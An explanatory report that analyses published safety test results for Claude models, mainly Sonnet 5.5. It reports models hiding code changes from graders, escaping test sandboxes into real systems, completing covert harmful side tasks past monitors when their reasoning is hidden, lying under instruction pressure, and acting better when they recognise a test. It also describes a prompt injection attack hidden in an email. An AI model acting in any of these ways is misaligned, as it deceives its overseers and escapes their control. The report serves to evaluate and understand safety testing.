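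A model can be even-handed and still evasive. The paired test compares two answers with each other, while judging evasiveness means comparing an answer with its question. For example, one user might ask whether voter ID laws prevent fraud, and another might ask whether they keep legitimate voters away. If the model tells both only that the issue is complicated and that people disagree, it treats them alike but tells neither anything about the evidence.

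The Stochastic Parrot found a mild version of this. Sonnet 5.5 declined to answer in 6 of 24 responses to yes-or-no questions, and it declined to give a one-word answer on both sides of the same question. This may well be sensible when a question has no honest one-word answer, but a paired test would not penalize it either way, because it is symmetrical.

Sonnet 5.5 refused less often than Sonnet 5 on the paired test. If it is still about as evasive overall on political requests, a larger share of its evasion is probably hedging. This is only a guess, because the refusal and evasion results come from tests that use different requests.

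### Factual questions

AI models sometimes state false information as if it were true, which developers call hallucination. To measure this, Anthropic asked the model factual questions on 41 subjects without letting it look anything up, and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. The test is very likely AA-Omniscience, which Anthropic used for Sonnet 5 and which also has 41 topics, all in economically relevant fields.

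The main result is a net score, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. Anthropic uses it because a model can get more right answers by guessing at everything. A wrong guess lowers the net score, while declining to answer leaves it unchanged.

Sonnet 5.5 got more questions right than Sonnet 5 and also slightly more wrong. Its net score was better than Sonnet 5's but below those of the other Claude models in the comparison. The following numbers are invented, for a test of 100 questions, and show how a model can make more errors and still get a higher net score:

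| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Newer model | 50 | 23 | 27 | 27 |

The newer model gives ten more right answers and only three more wrong ones, so its net score is seven points higher. Whether it is the better model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the older model scores 40 − 80 = −40 and the newer one 50 − 92 = −42, which puts the older model ahead. A net score that weights right and wrong answers equally is reasonable for casual questions but too lenient for, say, questions about drug doses.

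A less obvious problem is that when the newer model didn't get a question right, it was more likely than the older one to give a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. This follows from the direction of the real results and doesn't depend on the invented numbers. If right and wrong answers both increased on the same set of questions, the model must have declined fewer, so wrong answers made up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. In the invented example, that share rose from 20 of 60 (33%) for the older model to 23 of 50 (46%) for the newer one.

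Anthropic writes in the summary that an honest model should admit when it does not know an answer instead of guessing. Sonnet 5.5 is somewhat worse than Sonnet 5 by that standard, but its gain in knowledge was large enough to make up for this in the net score, which combines knowledge and honesty.

### Honesty under pressure

MASK is a public test of whether a model will say something it believes to be false under pressure from a user or its instructions. The testers ask the model a question under neutral conditions to find out what it believes, then put it in a situation that calls for a different answer and compare the two. For example, the instructions might tell the model to act as a company's spokesperson and protect the company's image, after which a customer asks about a defect that the model knows about. A model that is mistaken about the defect isn't lying, so MASK, unlike the factual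 test, separates honesty from knowledge.

Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 stuck to its beliefs less often than Sonnet 5 but more often than Opus 5.5. The summary gives only this ranking, without scores, so the decline from Sonnet 5 could be trivial or serious.

The order on MASK is nearly the reverse of the one for misleading behavior, where Opus 5.5 was best on most measures and Sonnet 5 was mostly the worst of the three. One possible explanation is that MASK pressures the model to lie, while much of the misleading behavior in the simulated sessions is unprompted, such as claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't. Newer models may have become less likely to mislead people unprompted but more likely to follow instructions, including bad ones. Sonnet 5.5's strong response to the system prompt on political requests would fit this explanation, but two results are not enough to establish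 it.

The distinction matters most to people who talk to the model through a company's product. They usually can't see the system prompt, so they can't know what the company has told the model to say.

### Undisclosed answers and hidden code changes

The remaining two honesty tests are about programming, and neither has its own section in the June card for Sonnet 5. That card instead has a section on whether the model reports flawed results uncritically.

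One of the newer tests gives the model a programming task whose answer it can already reach from the computer it is working on. For instance, a newer version of the same software might contain the fix. Anthropic measures how often the model uses that answer without telling the user. Good programmers often use existing fixes, so the fault is in failing to tell the user. A user who doesn't know where the code came from can't check whether they are allowed to use it, and may believe the model worked out a solution that it copied.

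Sonnet 5.5 did this less often than Sonnet 5 and slightly less often than Opus 5.5. This could reflect more honesty, or just more skill, since Sonnet 5.5 is a far better programmer than Sonnet 5 and should need to look for a ready-made answer less often. To tell these apart, we would need to know how often each model disclosed the source when it used the answer, which the summary doesn't report.

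The other test uses records of training sessions in which Claude altered code and hid the changes from the automated grader to pass. Anthropic asked each model to summarize the work in these records, without asking directly about the hidden changes. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2% of the time, about as often as Opus 5.5 and more often than the other Claude models in the comparison.

This is a strong result because the model had to disclose the changes without being asked. But it still left them out of about one summary in 26, and a user relying on the summary would have little reason to look for them. The test also measures only whether the model discloses hidden changes afterwards, not how often it makes them.

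The records come from sessions where Anthropic had already noticed the hiding. A model might be less forthcoming about subtler changes that neither the grading system nor Anthropic's staff caught, and a test built from known cases can't show whether it is. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests cannot detect every failure, according to Help Net Security.

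## Alignment tests and the risk of unintended behavior

Anthropic's broadest check on how a model behaves is the automated behavioral audit, in which AI models run Claude through simulated situations and other AI models score what it does. The audit covers honesty and much else, including whether Claude helps with misuse or oversteps its instructions.

### How the audit works

*Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of the method as Anthropic used it on an earlier model, describes how a session runs. The session starts from a scenario that a person wrote. An investigator model then writes Claude's system prompt, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools Claude uses. Afterward, a separate judge model scores Claude's behavior.

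In an invented example, the scenario might have an employee ask Claude to free up disk space. The investigator plays the employee and makes up a list of files that includes a colleague's only backup. The judge then checks whether Claude deletes the backup, asks first, or deletes it without saying so.

The investigator can also begin Claude's answer with bad behavior to see whether Claude continues it. If an approach fails, the investigator can rewind the conversation and try another. Because the audit searches for bad behavior rather than sampling ordinary use, a model probably misbehaves much less often with real users than in the audit.

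The judge scores about 30 aspects of behavior, covering safety, honesty, character and anything that might interfere with the evaluation. Anthropic explains that for bad behaviors, a lower score means a safer model. As with the misleading behaviors, the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

Help Net Security reports that the audit of Sonnet 5.5 covered about 1,850 scenarios, while Anthropic reports about 4,100 simulated sessions in its summary. These figures probably describe the same test, since one scenario can produce several sessions. For the earlier model, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 scenarios, or two per scenario. At that rate, 1,850 scenarios would produce 3,700 sessions, so Anthropic presumably ran some scenarios more than twice or added about 400 sessions from elsewhere. With so few runs per scenario, the audit can show how a model behaves across many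 situations, but not how consistently it behaves in each one.

### Results against Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5

Sonnet 5.5 did at least as well as Sonnet 5 on most of the audit's measures, according to Help Net Security. This implies that it did worse on a few, but Help Net Security doesn't name them, and Anthropic's summary breaks down only the honesty results. Anthropic found no evidence that the model pursued goals that conflicted with users' wishes.

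Sonnet 5 was also fairly easy to beat. In June, Anthropic found that it was safer overall than Sonnet 4.6 but showed somewhat more misaligned behavior than two stronger models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. A model could therefore improve on Sonnet 5 in most respects and still behave worse than Opus 4.8.

Sonnet 5.5 probably behaves less well overall than Opus 5.5, the more capable model. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model to date, and that it was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it was given. Opus 5.5 also did better than Sonnet 5.5 on most of the eight kinds of misleading behavior.

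### Why the risk rating went from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rates Sonnet 5.5 as having a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting in unintended ways. In June, it rated this risk as very low for Sonnet 5, though higher than for earlier Sonnets. A reader comparing only these two ratings might conclude that the newer model is more dangerous.

But Anthropic raised its general estimate between the two releases, in the August 2026 Risk Report, because of incidents in cybersecurity tests that became known in July. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic found three incidents across six of those runs. Exame counts Claude among the models that broke into real systems.

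Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the new rating to its "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures, not to a finding that newer models behave worse. Greater uncertainty is sensible, because Anthropic seems to have found the incidents only by going back through old records, which suggests it missed them, or at least their importance, at the time.

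So the new label doesn't show whether Sonnet 5.5 is worse than Sonnet 5 or equally safe, because Anthropic gives no revised rating for Sonnet 5 in the summary.

### Attempts to leave the test environment

Anthropic also tested how Sonnet 5.5 behaves inside an isolated environment. Exame reports that it tried to get out almost as rarely as Opus 5.5, and that it tests the environment's limits less than any other Anthropic model. Testing a limit could be as minor as checking whether a blocked web address is really blocked, so a model might do this fairly often without ever trying to leave.

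These results are encouraging, but Exame gives no figures for them. "Rarely" could mean once in a hundred runs or once in a hundred thousand, and the difference matters a lot for a model that people will run millions of times.

It also matters more for a model that is good at hacking. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1% of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5 and 3.3% for a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5. If Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 tried to leave equally often, Sonnet 5.5 would be far more likely to succeed and could do more damage afterwards.

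### Covert side tasks and readable reasoning

Another test measures whether a model can carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching it. Sonnet 5.5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic reports that when the reasoning was hidden, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded less often than Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 but more often than Sonnet 5.

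The summary gives no percentages for Sonnet 5.5. In the Haiku 5.5 entry, Anthropic reports that on one test with hidden reasoning, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time and Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6%. If the Sonnet 5.5 comparison used the same test, Sonnet 5.5's rate was below 49%. A rate close to 49% would mean that the monitor missed the side task almost half the time.

Anthropic attributes Haiku 5.5's low success rate partly to the model often declining to try and partly to the monitor catching most of its attempts. Declining is a sign of good conduct, but getting caught may only show a lack of skill, which a later model could gain. Anthropic doesn't separate the two causes for Sonnet 5.5, which succeeded more often than Sonnet 5, so the newer model could be more willing to try, more skilled, or both.

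The "low" rating also covers a wide range of models. Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 both have it, despite success rates of 49% and 6%, so it is little help in judging which model is safer. The rating is still defensible, because it is for catastrophic harm in the real world, where monitors can often read the reasoning and a model needs an inclination to cause harm as well as the ability.

Most of the reassurance therefore comes from being able to read the model's reasoning. Trade coverage reports that this reasoning has become less legible, but Anthropic's summary doesn't mention this, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed. The side-task result is some evidence against a serious loss of legibility, because a monitor that couldn't understand the reasoning would presumably have missed more. However, the monitor is automated and may follow text that a person would struggle with.

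If the reasoning became much harder to read, the result with hidden reasoning would be the better guide to the risk. It already is for any company that uses Sonnet 5.5 as an agent (a system that takes actions on a computer by itself) and monitors only its actions.

### Harmful requests and hidden instructions

An agent can also cause harm because someone asks it to. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 summary gives refusal rates for 112 harmful computer tasks and for the 61 forbidden cyber requests, both measured without Anthropic's product safeguards. The computer tasks involve surveillance and unauthorized data collection, harmful content, and large-scale abuse.

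| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Sonnet 5.5's lead over Opus 5.5 on coding is only 4.2 points, which on 61 requests is equivalent to two or three requests that one model always refuses and the other never does. Running each request ten times makes each model's result more precise but doesn't add new kinds of request, so a different set of 61 might well reverse the order.

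Opus 5.5 may also refuse less because it is more willing to help with security work in general. Anthropic reports in its card that, of the models tested, Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of helping with legitimate and dual-use security tasks and the lowest rate of refusing malicious ones. Haiku 5.5 did reasonably well at both, helping with 98.9% of permitted requests and refusing 84.3% of forbidden ones. Anthropic does not report there how many permitted requests Sonnet 5.5 helped with, so it is unclear whether its extra refusals came with less help on permitted requests.

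Sonnet 5.5 did worse on the computer tasks. It failed to refuse about one in five, more than the smaller and cheaper Haiku 5.5. The cyber filters probably help less here, since many of these tasks, such as collecting people's personal data, involve no hacking.

An agent can also do harm on behalf of someone who isn't its user. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email with invisible text telling it to forward the user's private messages. Gray Swan, an AI security company, built a benchmark for these attacks with British and American government institutes. It measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

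In Anthropic's comparison, the success rate was 83.2% for Haiku 4.5, 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% for Opus 5.5. The comparison has no figure for Sonnet 5.5, but Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5, so Sonnet 5.5's rate must be below 7.1%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 7.1% within 15 attempts would be about 0.5% per attempt.

A model can have a low overall attack success rate and still be vulnerable in one kind of task. Attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in only 0.2% of coding cases, but in 24.4% of cases where it operated a computer through its screen. Sonnet 5.5 may not share this weakness, but a customer who wants it to operate a computer this way would need the separate figure for that kind of task.

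### What the tests can miss

Anthropic's caveat that its tests can't catch every failure includes the possibility that Sonnet 5.5 has tendencies it hasn't identified, Exame reports. Part of the problem is simple arithmetic. Suppose a harmful behavior never appeared in 4,100 sessions. Its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,400, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no case at all:

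(1 − 1/1,400)^4,100 ≈ 0.05

The July incidents appeared in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, 4,100 sessions would have only a 16% chance of including at least one. The audit probably has a better chance because the investigator actively looks for problems, but only if the scenarios include the kind of situation in which they occur.

More sessions would not help if the model behaves better because it can tell that it is in a test. Earlier Claude models have had this problem. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's explanation for withholding full results from one test of Haiku 4.5. The test used extreme situations meant to provoke blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 wrote many times that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic expected that it often recognized this without writing it down.

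Anthropic partly blamed the design of that test, which consisted of many similar versions of three stories. The current audit has about 1,850 scenarios, so its plots should be much harder to recognize. But an AI model still plays the user and makes up the tool results, and Claude might learn to recognize that model's style.

Anthropic's summary doesn't report how often Sonnet 5.5 recognized that it was being tested. If it did so more often than Sonnet 5, some of its improvement in the audit may not carry over to real use. This would be harder to check if the model's reasoning were less legible, because the clearest sign is the model writing that it suspects a test.

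This also bears on the rating of "low". Anthropic's argument in the Risk Report rests in part on the claim that severe misalignment it doesn't know about, of a kind that would affect a model's behavior everywhere, is very unlikely. It gives four reasons, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the models in question, and their alignment tests. It says each reason shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent, but models that recognize tests would weaken at least two of them at once, the experience with earlier models and the alignment tests. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it believes.

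A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real system for a simulated one. During a hacking exercise, it might then attack a real company, believing the exercise required it. An audit of the model's intentions could miss this because the model would have no harmful intention.

Anthropic expanded its alignment testing for Opus 5.5 to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents, and it probably used much of this testing on Sonnet 5.5 six days later. Scenarios based on past incidents should make a repeat of July's failures easier to catch, but they are less likely to expose new kinds of failure.
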